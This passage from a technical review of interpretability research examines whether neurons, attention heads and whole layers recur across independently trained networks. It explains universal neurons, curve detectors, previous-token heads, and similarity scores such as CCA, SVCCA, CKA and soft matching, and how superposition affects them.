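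The definition starts by listing a neuron's activations on d inputs, which gives a vector z with d entries. A group of neurons then spans a space containing every weighted sum of their vectors. This is a sensible thing to compare because the next layer receives weighted sums of these activations. If two groups span the same space, a neuron in the next layer can get exactly the same information from either. Two groups X and Y match, within a tolerance ε, if

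distance(z_x, span of Y) ≤ ε‖z_x‖ for every x in X

and the same holds for every y in Y with respect to X. With ε = 0.5, the neurons of Y must account for at least 75% of the squared length of each vector in X.

To find the largest match, the algorithm starts with every neuron in both layers. It removes any neuron that the remaining neurons in the other layer cannot reproduce, and repeats this until there are none left to remove. Each removal leaves fewer neurons for reproducing those in the other layer, so it can lead to further removals. Wang and colleagues then look for simple matches, which cannot be built by joining smaller ones. Many simple matches with one neuron from each layer would mean that the networks correspond neuron by neuron, whereas only large simple matches would mean that they correspond only as groups of neurons.

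Wang and colleagues trained several versions of VGG and ResNet, two families of deeper image classifiers, using five starting points in each experiment. In most convolutional layers the largest match contained few neurons, and in the deep networks it contained almost none. Matches were larger in layers near the input and output. The researchers attribute this to the networks receiving the same images and to accurate networks having to produce the same correct answers. Even in these layers, they found very few small simple matches.

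The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Li and colleagues also found few good pairs in the deeper layers, and weighted sums did not help much there either. Part of the remaining difference comes from how each paper defines a match. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.5 share only 25% of their variance, while Wang and colleagues require 75% at ε = 0.5. These figures are only roughly comparable because Wang and colleagues do not subtract the mean activation. The papers also studied different networks, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the measure and how much from the architecture. Wang and colleagues ask whether networks really learn different representations or whether their measure is the wrong one.

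### Curve detectors in several image networks

Researchers can also identify a neuron by what it detects, without computing correlations between networks. Olah and colleagues did this with curve detectors in InceptionV1. These neurons respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover the full 360 degrees.

The researchers first adjusted an image until it activated the neuron strongly, which produced an image of curves. They then checked which photographs activated the neuron most, and drew artificial curves to test its response to different angles and backgrounds. When they gradually rotated a photograph that activated one detector, its response faded and the detector for the next orientation responded instead. The weights were also consistent with curve detection. A curve detector receives positive weights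 from simpler curve detectors with a similar orientation, arranged along the path of the curve, and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation.

High-low frequency detectors are a less obvious example. They respond when one side of a small area has fine detail and the other is smooth, as often happens at the edge of an object against a blurred background. Olah and colleagues had not expected to find such neurons, but could study them with the same methods.

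They found both kinds of detector in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet, and also in models trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. Changing the architecture or the training data is a harder test of recurrence than changing the seed. But they did their detailed analysis in InceptionV1 and gave only examples from the other networks. They wrote that it would be better evidence to show that the same pattern of weights connects the same features in several networks. The examples also don't show what share of a network's neurons recur, because the researchers picked two striking families rather than testing every neuron.

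### Universal neurons in language models

Gurnee and colleagues compared five versions of GPT2-medium, a language model with 98,304 neurons, that differed only in their random seed. They ran 100 million tokens of text through the models and correlated each neuron in the first model with every neuron in the other four, regardless of layer.

Since every neuron has a best match, however poor, the researchers needed to know how good a match to expect if individual neurons had no special role. They multiplied the activations of each layer in the other models by a random matrix, which amounts roughly to rotating the layer. Each element of the rotated layer is a random mixture of neurons. They then looked for the best match among these mixtures and defined a neuron's excess correlation as

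excess = average over the four models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a mixture)

If a neuron's best matches average 0.80 and its best mixtures average 0.25, the excess is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, a threshold they acknowledge is arbitrary.

Only 1,253 neurons in GPT2-medium, about 1.3%, passed. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, another language model, but 4.16% in GPT2-small. The researchers suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons, but Pythia-160M is close to GPT2-small in size, so this would not explain its low share. They leave the question open.

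A neuron that had a good match in one model usually had good matches in all of them. For each universal neuron, the correlation with its best match in each model varied little, with an average gap of only 0.105 between the highest and lowest values. Universal neurons also differed from the rest in ways the correlation does not directly measure. They tended to have larger weights, and they were inactive on most tokens but occasionally very active, as expected of a neuron that detects one specific thing.

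To find out what these neurons detect, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test gives every token a yes-or-no label, such as whether it contains a digit. The score is the share of the variance in the neuron's activation that the label explains:

score = 1 − [(1 − β)·variance on "no" tokens + β·variance on "yes" tokens] / total variance

where β is the share of tokens labelled "yes". If the neuron has one constant activation on the "yes" tokens and another on the "no" tokens, the score is 1.

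The researchers used these tests to sort many of the universal neurons into families. The most common are unigram neurons, which respond to one particular word or part of a word and occur mostly in the first two layers. Some respond to a single letter, and the researchers found such neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. Other neurons respond to the previous token, for instance when it contains a comma, or to a token's position in the text regardless of what the token is. Others respond to grammatical properties such as negation and plurals, or to subjects such as medicine or places in Canada.

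The researchers then looked at how neurons affect the model's output. Some raise the probability of a related set of tokens and others lower it. In all five versions of GPT2-medium, neurons that raise probabilities became more common after the middle of the network, but neurons that lower them were more common near the end. Five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. The pattern describes how many neurons of each kind a layer contains, so it can hold even where most individual neurons have no counterpart in another model.

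Many universal neurons had near-duplicates within the same model. GPT2-medium, for example, had 105 neurons that responded to the marker at the start of a text. Few of the duplicates had almost identical weights, so they may respond alike on common inputs and differently on rare ones. Duplicates make it hard to match individual neurons between models, but this doesn't necessarily weaken the comparison with biology. A retina contains many starburst cells, and nobody tries to pair each one with a particular cell in another retina. A family of neurons is therefore a better candidate for a type than a single neuron.

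Gurnee and colleagues concluded that studying individual neurons is the wrong way to understand most of what a network does. One likely reason is superposition, because two networks that spread the same features over their neurons in different ways will have few neurons in common.

### When universal neurons appear and what happens without them

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five versions of GPT2-small through training. They measured excess correlation on 5 million tokens after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps (a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through). They counted a neuron as universal if its excess correlation with a single other model was high enough, rather than averaging its excess correlation over four models. They then averaged the resulting shares of universal neurons.

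| Training steps | Excess above 0.6 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.00% | 4.74% | 9.58% |
| 200,000 | 2.35% | 5.56% | 10.99% |
| 300,000 | 2.41% | 5.71% | 11.33% |

Most of the universal neurons were already present at the first measurement, so the study shows that these appeared in the first quarter of training, but not when in that quarter. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 multiplies the share of universal neurons by almost five, which is a far larger effect than that of the stage of training.

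Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one measurement during a model's training were still universal at a later one. The figure was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in the middle layers.

The researchers also tested what the neurons contribute by ablating them (setting their outputs to zero). Ablating all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially and made them worse, and those in the first layer had by far the largest effect. Ablating non-universal neurons changed little. But the paper describes this comparison group both as "control" neurons and as all non-universal neurons, and does not give its size. If the group contained about 95% of the model's neurons, the small effect would be very surprising. If it was a smaller sample, it would have to match the universal neurons in number, layer and weight size for the comparison to be fair. Weight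 size matters because Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have large weights, and removing such neurons may do more damage whether or not they recur.

The experiment therefore supports the claim that universal neurons matter to the models that contain them. It does not show that two matched neurons have the same function, because Nandan and colleagues removed neurons in groups and did not compare the effect of removing one neuron with that of removing its partner.

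### Attention heads recur in time more than in place

The best-known recurring attention head is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has appeared before. If a text contains "the cat" and later "the" again, an induction head attends to the token that followed the first "the" and makes "cat" more likely. The induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that attends from each token to the one before it. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) reports that Catherine Olsson and others found induction heads at similar relative depths in models of various sizes.

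In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) measured how small changes to each head's weights in a two-layer model with 3 million parameters affect the prediction of particular tokens. They compared the resulting profiles to the gene expression of cells. The profiles sorted tokens into much the same groups in all four versions of the model, including a group for the repeated sequences that induction heads handle.

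Trott studied the simpler previous-token heads in nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The measure was the average share of a head's attention that goes to the token immediately before:

R = [A(2,1) + A(3,2) + … + A(n,n−1)] / (n − 1)

Here A(i,j) is the attention from token i to token j in a sentence of n tokens. For each training run, Trott tracked the highest score of any head. This score rose sharply at around 1,000 training steps, after the model had seen about 2 billion of its 300 billion training tokens. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same model size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes. In the larger models, the score began rising slightly earlier and reached a higher peak.

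The location of these heads varied more. In the smallest model, the strongest previous-token head was in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) found the same split for a more specific behaviour. They used phrases such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", in which the first word settles the meaning of the second, and looked for the head that attended most from "lamb" to the word before it. In all nine seeds of Pythia-14M, this head's attention changed most between training steps 1,000 and 2,000, but the head was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

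They also tested whether such heads respond to the word that settles the meaning. In the standard version of Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 seemed to do so. When the researchers changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", one head still attended to "friendly", but the other switched to "of". The second head was mostly attending to whatever came just before, which the original phrases could not have revealed. Any match based on a narrow set of inputs could be mistaken in the same way.

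Disabling the two heads made the model worse at distinguishing the meanings, but disabling two other heads in the same layer did less harm. In Pythia-410M, disabling the six most promising heads had a far smaller effect, perhaps because a model with 16 times as many heads has others that do similar work. Rivière and Trott did not disable heads in the other seeds, so they showed that a similar head recurs but not that each network depends on it equally.

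### Neurons and heads as candidate types

Most single neurons in language models do not reappear when the network is trained again. A biologist who could match only one cell in 80 to a counterpart in the next mouse would not have a useful system of types. Broader families of neurons and attention heads recur more reliably. Curve detectors appeared in every image model that Olah and colleagues examined carefully, and previous-token attention developed in all four sizes of Pythia. But a family with a broad definition recurs more easily. Any head that attends strongly to the previous token counts as a previous-token head, so two of them may have little else in common.

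Independent evidence can show whether the same neurons and attention heads appear when a network is trained again. Trott borrows from neuroscience in proposing to compare units by their function, position, time of development, relations to other units and location in the space of possible weights. Trott considers only function strictly necessary, but finds a shared identity more convincing when the other criteria also match. The Pythia heads match in timing and only loosely in position. By Trott's standard, the evidence is strongest for curve detectors, but mainly within InceptionV1, where researchers traced their connections.

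Researchers have hardly tested whether a match predicts what a unit does. In the closest case, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of GPT2-medium that has almost no direct effect on which tokens the model predicts. When they fixed its activation at high values, the model spread its probability more evenly over the possible next tokens. A neuron in the layer before, with nearly opposite output weights, had the reverse effect. They found a similar pair in GPT2-small, with even stronger effects. But they identified these neurons by their weights, not by matching activations, so the result does not show that a high correlation would have predicted the effect.

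Findings have accumulated mainly for families of neurons and attention heads. Gurnee and colleagues looked for position neurons because other researchers had described them in a different series of language models, and they found similar patterns in GPT2. Researchers can likewise use earlier work on induction heads to look for a specific circuit in a new model, but they still have to find the heads in each model and check what they do there.

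## What do whole-layer scores such as SVCCA and CKA show?

Two networks can hold the same information and divide it differently among their neurons, and then pairing neurons one by one finds few good matches. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, explain why such a difference need not affect what the networks compute. Write a layer's activations as a table X, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and the next layer's incoming weights as W. The next layer then receives XW. Now mix the neurons with any invertible matrix A (a mixing that another matrix can undo) and adjust the weights to compensate:

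(XA)(A⁻¹W) = XW

The next layer receives exactly the same numbers, even though the columns of XA may look nothing like those of X.

Researchers therefore started to compare whole layers. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) treats a layer as the space spanned by its neurons' activations, as did the strict test that found almost no matching groups of neurons. Its first example uses two small networks that learned the same four simple functions from different starting weights. The most active neurons in their last hidden layers looked quite different, but the best-matched weighted sums of neurons were almost identical apart from sign.

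### Canonical correlation and SVCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a general statistical method for relating two sets of measurements. Take two layers, X and Y, with activations on the same inputs, and subtract each neuron's mean. The first step is to find the weights w and s that make a weighted sum of neurons in X correlate as strongly as possible with a weighted sum of neurons in Y:

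ρ₁ = maximum over w and s of corr(Xw, Ys)

The next two sums must correlate as strongly as possible while having no correlation with the first two. This gives ρ₂, and so on. If the smaller layer has c neurons, there are c correlations, and their average serves as the similarity of the two layers:

CCA similarity = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_c) / c

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, derive all the correlations at once. If Σ_XX and Σ_YY hold the covariances within each layer and Σ_XY those between the layers, the correlations are the singular values of

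Σ_XX^(−1/2) Σ_XY Σ_YY^(−1/2)

A matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches space along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The two outer factors rescale each layer so that it has equal variance in every direction. As a result, the CCA similarity stays the same under any invertible linear map of either layer, such as rotating it, multiplying one neuron's activation by a thousand or mixing all the neurons together.

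This tolerance is also a weakness, because CCA gives a direction along which the activations barely vary as much weight as one that accounts for most of the variance. Raghu and colleagues therefore begin with a singular value decomposition, which ranks a layer's directions by variance. They keep enough of the top directions to account for 99% of the variance, drop the rest as mostly noise, and apply CCA to the directions they kept. The SVCCA (singular vector CCA) similarity is the average of the resulting correlations.

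They also tested whether the directions matter to the network. They trained two image classifiers from different seeds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and ranked the directions the two shared. When they restricted a layer of 512 neurons to the top 25 directions, without retraining, the network was nearly as accurate as before. Keeping only the 100 neurons most important to the top 20 directions gave lower accuracy than keeping those 20 directions, which suggests that each direction was spread over at least five neurons on average. The first result is some evidence that the network uses the directions that recur across seeds, though it applies to the directions as a group, not to each one.

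Morcos and colleagues found that dropping the low-variance directions did not remove all the noise. They compared a layer during training with the same layer at the end, and many of the canonical correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. They then followed the 100 directions that had settled earliest and the 100 that had settled least. The early ones stayed stable for the rest of training and the others drifted. Their remedy, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

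PWCCA similarity = α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + … + α_cρ_c

where αᵢ is proportional to Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, zⱼ⟩|

Here hᵢ is the list of values that the i-th weighted sum takes over the inputs, zⱼ is the list of activations of neuron j, and the weights add up to 1. A sum that accounts for more of the neurons' activity gets a larger weight. The weights come from only one of the two layers, so comparing X with Y can give a different result from comparing Y with X.

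Morcos and colleagues used this score to compare five networks trained on CIFAR-10 with five trained on the same photographs with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize. In the early layers, all ten networks were about equally similar to one another. In the later layers, the networks trained on true labels resembled each other much more than the memorizing networks did. The memorizing networks were no more similar to each other than to the networks trained on true labels, despite having learned the same shuffled labels. Identical data and architecture are therefore not enough to make later layers alike.

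### Comparing inputs instead of neurons

Kornblith and colleagues object to any score that is unaffected by every invertible linear map. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and the neurons' activations are sufficiently varied, some weighted sum of the neurons can reproduce any list of numbers, one per input. Every such layer therefore gets the same score, whatever it has learned. Some convolutional layers do have more neurons than the training set has images. How much the activations vary along a direction is also informative, because networks trained from different seeds develop similar high-variance directions. CCA gives agreement on these directions no extra weight.

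Their alternative, centered kernel alignment (CKA), starts from the inputs. For each layer, make a table of how similar every pair of inputs is, using the dot product of their activations. In matrix form the tables are XXᵀ and YYᵀ. If one network has similar activations for two photographs of dogs and very different ones for a dog and a truck, the question is whether the other network does too. To compare the tables, multiply them entry by entry and add up the products. The total is equal to

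‖YᵀX‖²

where ‖·‖² means the sum of the squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX is, up to a constant, the covariance between one neuron in Y and one neuron in X. Comparing the layers input by input therefore comes to the same thing as adding up the squared covariances of all possible pairs of neurons. Dividing by what each layer scores against itself gives a number between 0 and 1:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

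This is linear CKA, the usual version. Other versions replace the dot product with another measure of similarity between inputs, such as the RBF kernel, which can give more weight to inputs that lie close together. Neuroscientists had long used such tables to compare brains, a method called representational similarity analysis (RSA). Alex Williams points out in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* that RSA and CKA are equivalent when RSA also subtracts the means.

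A rotation leaves all the dot products between inputs unchanged, so it leaves CKA unchanged too. Stretching a single neuron does not. Kornblith and colleagues compare the scores as follows:

| Change to a layer | CCA | SVCCA | PWCCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all activations by the same number | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Rotate the layer | No effect | No effect | Can change the score | No effect |
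| Apply any invertible linear map | No effect | No effect only if the first step keeps the same directions | Can change the score | Can change the score |

PWCCA is the odd one out because its weights add up contributions from individual neurons, and a rotation changes what those neurons are.

### Finding the same layer in another network

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a check on all these scores. If two networks differ only in their random seed, layer 4 of one should be more similar to layer 4 of the other than to any other layer. They trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and counted how often each score was highest for the corresponding layer. They repeated the test with ten transformers trained to translate English into German, taking the activations at four points within each of 12 sublayers.

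| Score | Right layer, image networks | Right sublayer, transformers (range over four points) |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, average correlation | 1.4% | 85.3–94.9% |
| CCA, average squared correlation | 10.6% | 87.8–95.3% |
| SVCCA, average correlation | 9.9% | 75.9–89.5% |
| SVCCA, average squared correlation | 15.1% | 84.7–90.8% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9–83.7% |
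| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |

In the image networks, CKA was almost always right, while the CCA scores did about as well as guessing among nine layers, or worse. CKA is best known for this result. In the transformer, all the scores did far better than chance, and both versions of plain CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points. CCA probably did better there partly because the transformer's layers all have the same width and the test's 75,804 tokens gave it plenty of data.

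CKA also matched layers sensibly between networks of different depth, where layers can't be matched by number alone. When Kornblith and colleagues compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the early layers were similar and the later ones less so. Untrained networks were much less similar to either trained group.

The test finds a matching layer, though, and a layer is closer to a brain region than to a cell type. An anatomist who finds the retina of a new species knows where to look for starburst cells but has not yet found one. Similarly, a high CKA between two layers narrows the search for a matching unit to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates, much as layer depth does in networks of the same design. Matching layers could still be useful. Neuroscientists constantly use atlases of corresponding regions in different species.

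### A perfect score that identifies no neuron

A small example shows how little CKA reveals about single neurons. Take a layer with two neurons, x₁ and x₂, whose activations have a mean of zero, a variance of 1 and no correlation with each other. A second network has the same layer rotated by 45 degrees:

y₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2

y₂ = (x₂ − x₁)/√2

These neurons also have a variance of 1 and no correlation with each other. The correlation between x₁ and y₁ is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the other three pairs have the same correlation apart from one minus sign. To get CKA, square the four correlations and add them up, which gives 4 × 0.5 = 2. Each layer compared with itself contributes √2 to the bottom of the fraction, so

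CKA = 2 / (√2 × √2) = 1

The score is perfect, but each neuron shares only half of its variance with its best match in the other network. That match isn't unique, because x₁ is as strongly related to y₁ as to y₂. The best correlation falls further when neurons mix more features. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, show that if each neuron in one network represents a single feature and each neuron in the other mixes n features equally, the best correlation is 1/√n, or about 0.58 for three features.

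Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, applied a random rotation to the 64 filters in AlexNet's first layer, many of which detect edges at particular angles. The edge detectors all but disappeared, leaving patterns with little recognisable structure. CKA and CCA cannot distinguish the rotated layer from the original, at least before the ReLU step, though the difference would matter to a researcher cataloguing edge detectors.

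CCA and SVCCA produce pairs of matching directions as well as an overall score. These directions are poor candidates for types because they depend on which two networks the researcher compares, so comparing with a third network would give a new list. They are also not unique when several correlations are equal. In the example above, both canonical correlations are 1, so any pair of perpendicular directions in the first layer has a perfect partner in the second.

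### How CKA can mislead

CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variance. Kornblith and colleagues make this explicit by rewriting the formula as

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ rᵢⱼ² / (√(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ μⱼ²))

where λᵢ and μⱼ are the variances along the main directions of the two layers and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between direction i in one layer and direction j in the other. Suppose each layer has one direction with a variance of 10 and nine with a variance of 1. The two networks agree perfectly on the first direction and have nothing in common on the other nine. CKA is then 100/109, or about 0.92, while the average canonical correlation is only 0.1.

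Something like this happens in trained networks. In the 64-neuron layer just before the output, two of Kornblith and colleagues' networks shared a space of only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. *Representation biases* (2025) gives a reason to expect such partial agreement. Networks tend to represent easily learned features more strongly than difficult ones, so two systems can score as highly similar when they agree on only some of the features they compute.

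A few extreme inputs can have the same effect as a dominant direction. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* that, in most of their language models, the first token of a sentence, and sometimes the last, had activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They excluded these tokens because they inflated the similarity measure. That measure was not CKA, but tokens that account for most of a layer's variance would dominate CKA too.

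Too few inputs also push CKA upwards. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared tables of random numbers that had no relation to each other, and ordinary CKA rose as they added columns. They quote an approximation for this case. For two layers with P neurons each and N inputs, it simplifies to

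CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1)

Unrelated layers with 1,000 neurons should have a CKA score of about 0.09 on 10,000 inputs and 0.50 on 1,000 inputs. With 100,000 neurons and 1,000 inputs, the score should be 0.99. Entries that compare each input with itself inflate the score because they are large in any layer. A debiased version of CKA corrects for them and stays near zero for random data.

The correction made a large difference when Murphy and colleagues compared image networks with recordings of people looking at photographs. They shuffled the recordings to pair brain responses with the wrong photographs. For brain scans, ordinary CKA was only slightly higher with the correct pairing than with the shuffled one, and for magnetic recordings from outside the head there was no difference. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data and slightly positive for the correctly matched scans. The problem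 is worst in neuroscience, where inputs are scarce, but it can affect any wide layer. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that most versions of CKA stabilized with 10,000 images, while a version sensitive to small distances needed 30,000.

CKA can also change when the network's behaviour does not. Murphy and colleagues cite work by Davari and others, who showed that shifting the activations of a subset of inputs changes the score, and that one can raise or lower it almost at will without altering what the network does. For example, if later layers don't use some direction, adding a large signal along it changes CKA but not the output.

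CKA can also understate how much two networks' features overlap. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) shows that two networks with identical features can get a lower CKA than two that share only some of them.

### Do similar scores mean similar function?

There is some evidence that whole-layer scores track what networks do. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design with different starting weights and learning rates (the size of the steps in training). The networks formed five groups when sorted by the CCA distance between their eighth layers. These groups were almost the same as those from earlier work, which had sorted the same kind of networks by how well they kept working as researchers disabled more and more of their neurons. The two measurements are quite different, so their agreement is good evidence that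 the score reflects something about how the networks work.

In the same paper, networks that were more similar to each other were also more accurate on new images, with a correlation of −0.96 between CCA distance and accuracy. But these networks differed in width, and wider networks were both more accurate and more alike, so width could explain the whole correlation.

Kornblith and colleagues checked CKA against function within a single network. They made a network eight times deeper by repeating its layers, which reduced its accuracy. According to CKA, more than half of its layers were very similar to the last one. They then trained a simple classifier on the activations of each layer. The classifiers' accuracy stopped improving with depth less than halfway through the network, so the later layers were doing little, as the CKA scores had indicated.

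All three results concern whole layers or whole networks, and Davari's work shows that the link does not always hold. Williams counts well over 30 similarity measures in use and advises neuroscientists to report several. He compares research on these measures with kidney research in the 1960s, when biologists found that desert mammals, which produce very concentrated urine, have a thicker inner kidney. The finding mattered because it helped them work out how the kidney concentrates urine. On this view, a similarity score is useful if it helps researchers find a mechanism, and ranking models by their scores has little value in itself.

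### Soft matching keeps neurons distinct

Khosla and Williams wanted a score that changes when a layer is rotated but not when its neurons are reordered. One-to-one matching has this property but requires layers of equal size. Matching each neuron to its best partner works for layers of any size but favours large networks. In one of their examples, networks X and Y have three neurons each and nothing in common, while network Z has six neurons, three like those of X and three like those of Y. Under the best-partner rule, X and Y both match Z perfectly but score zero against each other.

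Their solution, soft matching, lets a neuron divide itself among several partners. If rᵢⱼ is the correlation between neuron i in the first layer and neuron j in the second, the score is

soft matching = maximum over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ

Pᵢⱼ is the share of the match that goes to that pair. Each neuron's shares must add up to 1 divided by the number of neurons in its layer. If one layer has two neurons and the other has three, the shares add up to 1/2 for each neuron in the first layer and 1/3 for each neuron in the second, so at least one neuron must be matched with more than one other. When the layers are the same size, the best solution is an ordinary one-to-one match, and the score is the average correlation of the pairs. Network Z now scores 0.5 against both X and Y. The two layers rotated by 45 degrees, which have a CKA of 1, score 0.71.

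Soft matching, the stricter score, also showed differences that linear regression did not. Khosla and Williams compared four image models with three visual pathways in the human brain, including the ventral stream, which specialises in recognising objects. When they used linear regression to predict brain activity from the models, the results followed a similar pattern for all four models and all three pathways. With soft matching, the models scored higher on the ventral stream than on the other two pathways, as one would expect of models trained to recognise objects. Convolutional networks also matched that stream better than transformers did.

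### Are the neurons' own axes special?

Researchers can use a score of this kind to test whether individual neurons recur more than chance would allow. Khosla and Williams took a layer from each of two trained networks and gradually rotated one of the layers. The rotation should make no difference if networks learn the same space but place their neurons in it arbitrarily, but the soft matching score should fall as the rotation increases if networks tend to arrive at similar neurons. The score fell steadily in both early and late layers, and it did so again when the two networks had different architectures and when they were trained on different datasets. The test resembles Gurnee and colleagues' comparison with random mixtures of neurons, but soft matching gives one figure for the whole layer.

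A likely reason is the nonlinear step. The argument that mixing the neurons makes no difference holds for the weights of the next layer, but ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so mixing neurons before ReLU is not the same as mixing them after it. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls the neurons' axes a privileged basis when the network's design encourages features to line up with them, but adds that features often don't. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested the nonlinear function's role by building functions that single out other directions. After training, activations clustered around those directions instead of the neurons' axes. The task may also contribute. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that a task's constraints can lead separate networks to the same axes.

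Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, got less encouraging results when they paired neurons one to one across networks trained from different starting weights. They reasoned that if training led to one standard set of neurons, very wide networks should come close to it. But making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly improved the match. In all but the narrowest networks, neurons matched less well between two trained networks than between two untrained ones.

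Yet the same researchers found that a network cannot work with just any axes. They rotated the first layer of a trained image classifier at random, froze it, and retrained all the later layers, then did the same to the second layer, and so on. Even after retraining, the network was about as inaccurate as one with frozen layers of random weights. Still, many different sets of axes seem to be suitable. Brown and colleagues also found that when they copied the first two blocks of layers from one network into another and trained only the rest, the neurons in the two networks' later layers matched much better.

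The two papers are compatible because they use different baselines, and a result can be well above one and below the other. Khosla and Williams show that trained neurons match better than random mixtures of trained neurons do. Brown and colleagues show that the match is still far from perfect and that training does not necessarily improve it.

De Varda and colleagues extended the rotation test to 12 language models from six families. They studied the residual stream, a running list of numbers to which each layer adds its output. No nonlinear function acts separately on the numbers in this list, so there is less reason to expect special axes. They used some of 627 sentences to match each unit in one model with the most correlated unit in another, then measured the correlation on the rest. The correlation averaged 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. It was higher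 with the models' own axes in all 12 pairs of models, so the difference is almost certainly real. But at a correlation of 0.27, a unit and its match share about 7% of their variance, which is far too little to call them the same unit.

The advantage of the models' own axes appeared mostly during training. For pairs of Pythia models trained from different seeds, it averaged 0.003 before training and 0.014 at the end across five model sizes, and much of the increase came late. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam, the usual training algorithm, may be responsible because it adjusts the step size for each weight separately. An average over all units could also hide a few excellent matches, like the small share of universal neurons in GPT2, among thousands of poor ones.

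The researchers then searched for the rotation that gave the best match. In all 12 models, the best rotation scored higher than the model's own axes on every comparison with another model, human brain activity or a linguistic feature. This improvement was usually much larger than the one those axes had shown over a random rotation. One rotation per model was enough for all 16 sets of linguistic features, which ranged from verb agreement to how pleasant a word is. Each model therefore has a set of perpendicular directions that line up with these features far better than its individual units do.

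## Why can two networks hold the same features and still score as different?

Neuron matching, soft matching and CKA all use a layer's activations. In superposition, these activations depend both on which features are present and on the directions the network uses for them. Two networks can represent the same features along differently arranged directions, and these scores will then understate how much the networks have in common.

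Let f be a list of the strengths of n features on one input, and let A be a table whose columns are the directions that one network uses for these features. Each of the network's m neurons has a row in the table, which shows how much of each feature that neuron carries. A second network, trained from another seed, has its own table B:

h_A = A f

h_B = B f

The features f are the same in both equations, but the activations h_A and h_B differ. A and B are the networks' mixing matrices.

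### Mixed neurons make poor matches

Assume for now that the features are uncorrelated and all have a variance of 1, and scale each neuron so that the squares of its weights add up to 1. The correlation between a neuron in the first network and a neuron in the second is then

r = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

where a and b are the two neurons' weights for each feature. The limit of 0.58 for a neuron that mixes three features equally follows directly. The neuron has a weight of 1/√3 for each feature, so that is also its correlation with a neuron that carries only one of them, and no amount of extra data will raise it.

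Matches can also be poor when both networks mix their features to the same degree but in different combinations. In an example from Longon and colleagues, one network's neurons carry features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while the other's carry 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. Each neuron shares one feature with its best partner, so with equal weights their correlation is 1/√2 × 1/√2 = 0.5. Li and colleagues counted the neurons with no match above 0.5, which would include every neuron in this example. The average correlation can reach 1 only if both networks mix their features in the same way, apart from the order of the neurons.

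### In superposition, CKA compares the mixing

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Representational Alignment of Neural Systems in Superposition*, work out what happens to linear CKA. Put the feature strengths in a table F, with a row for each input and a column for each feature. The two layers' activations are then X = FAᵀ and Y = FBᵀ, and the top of the CKA formula becomes

‖YᵀX‖² = ‖B FᵀF Aᵀ‖²

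If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, FᵀF is close to a multiple of the identity matrix once there are enough inputs. It therefore cancels out of the fraction, which leaves

CKA = Σᵢⱼ (G_A)ᵢⱼ (G_B)ᵢⱼ / (‖G_A‖ · ‖G_B‖)

where G_A = AᵀA and G_B = BᵀB are the networks' Gram matrices. Entry (i, j) of a Gram matrix is the dot product of the directions for features i and j, so it shows how much these two features interfere. CKA is therefore high when the same pairs of features interfere in both networks. The feature strengths have dropped out of the formula altogether.

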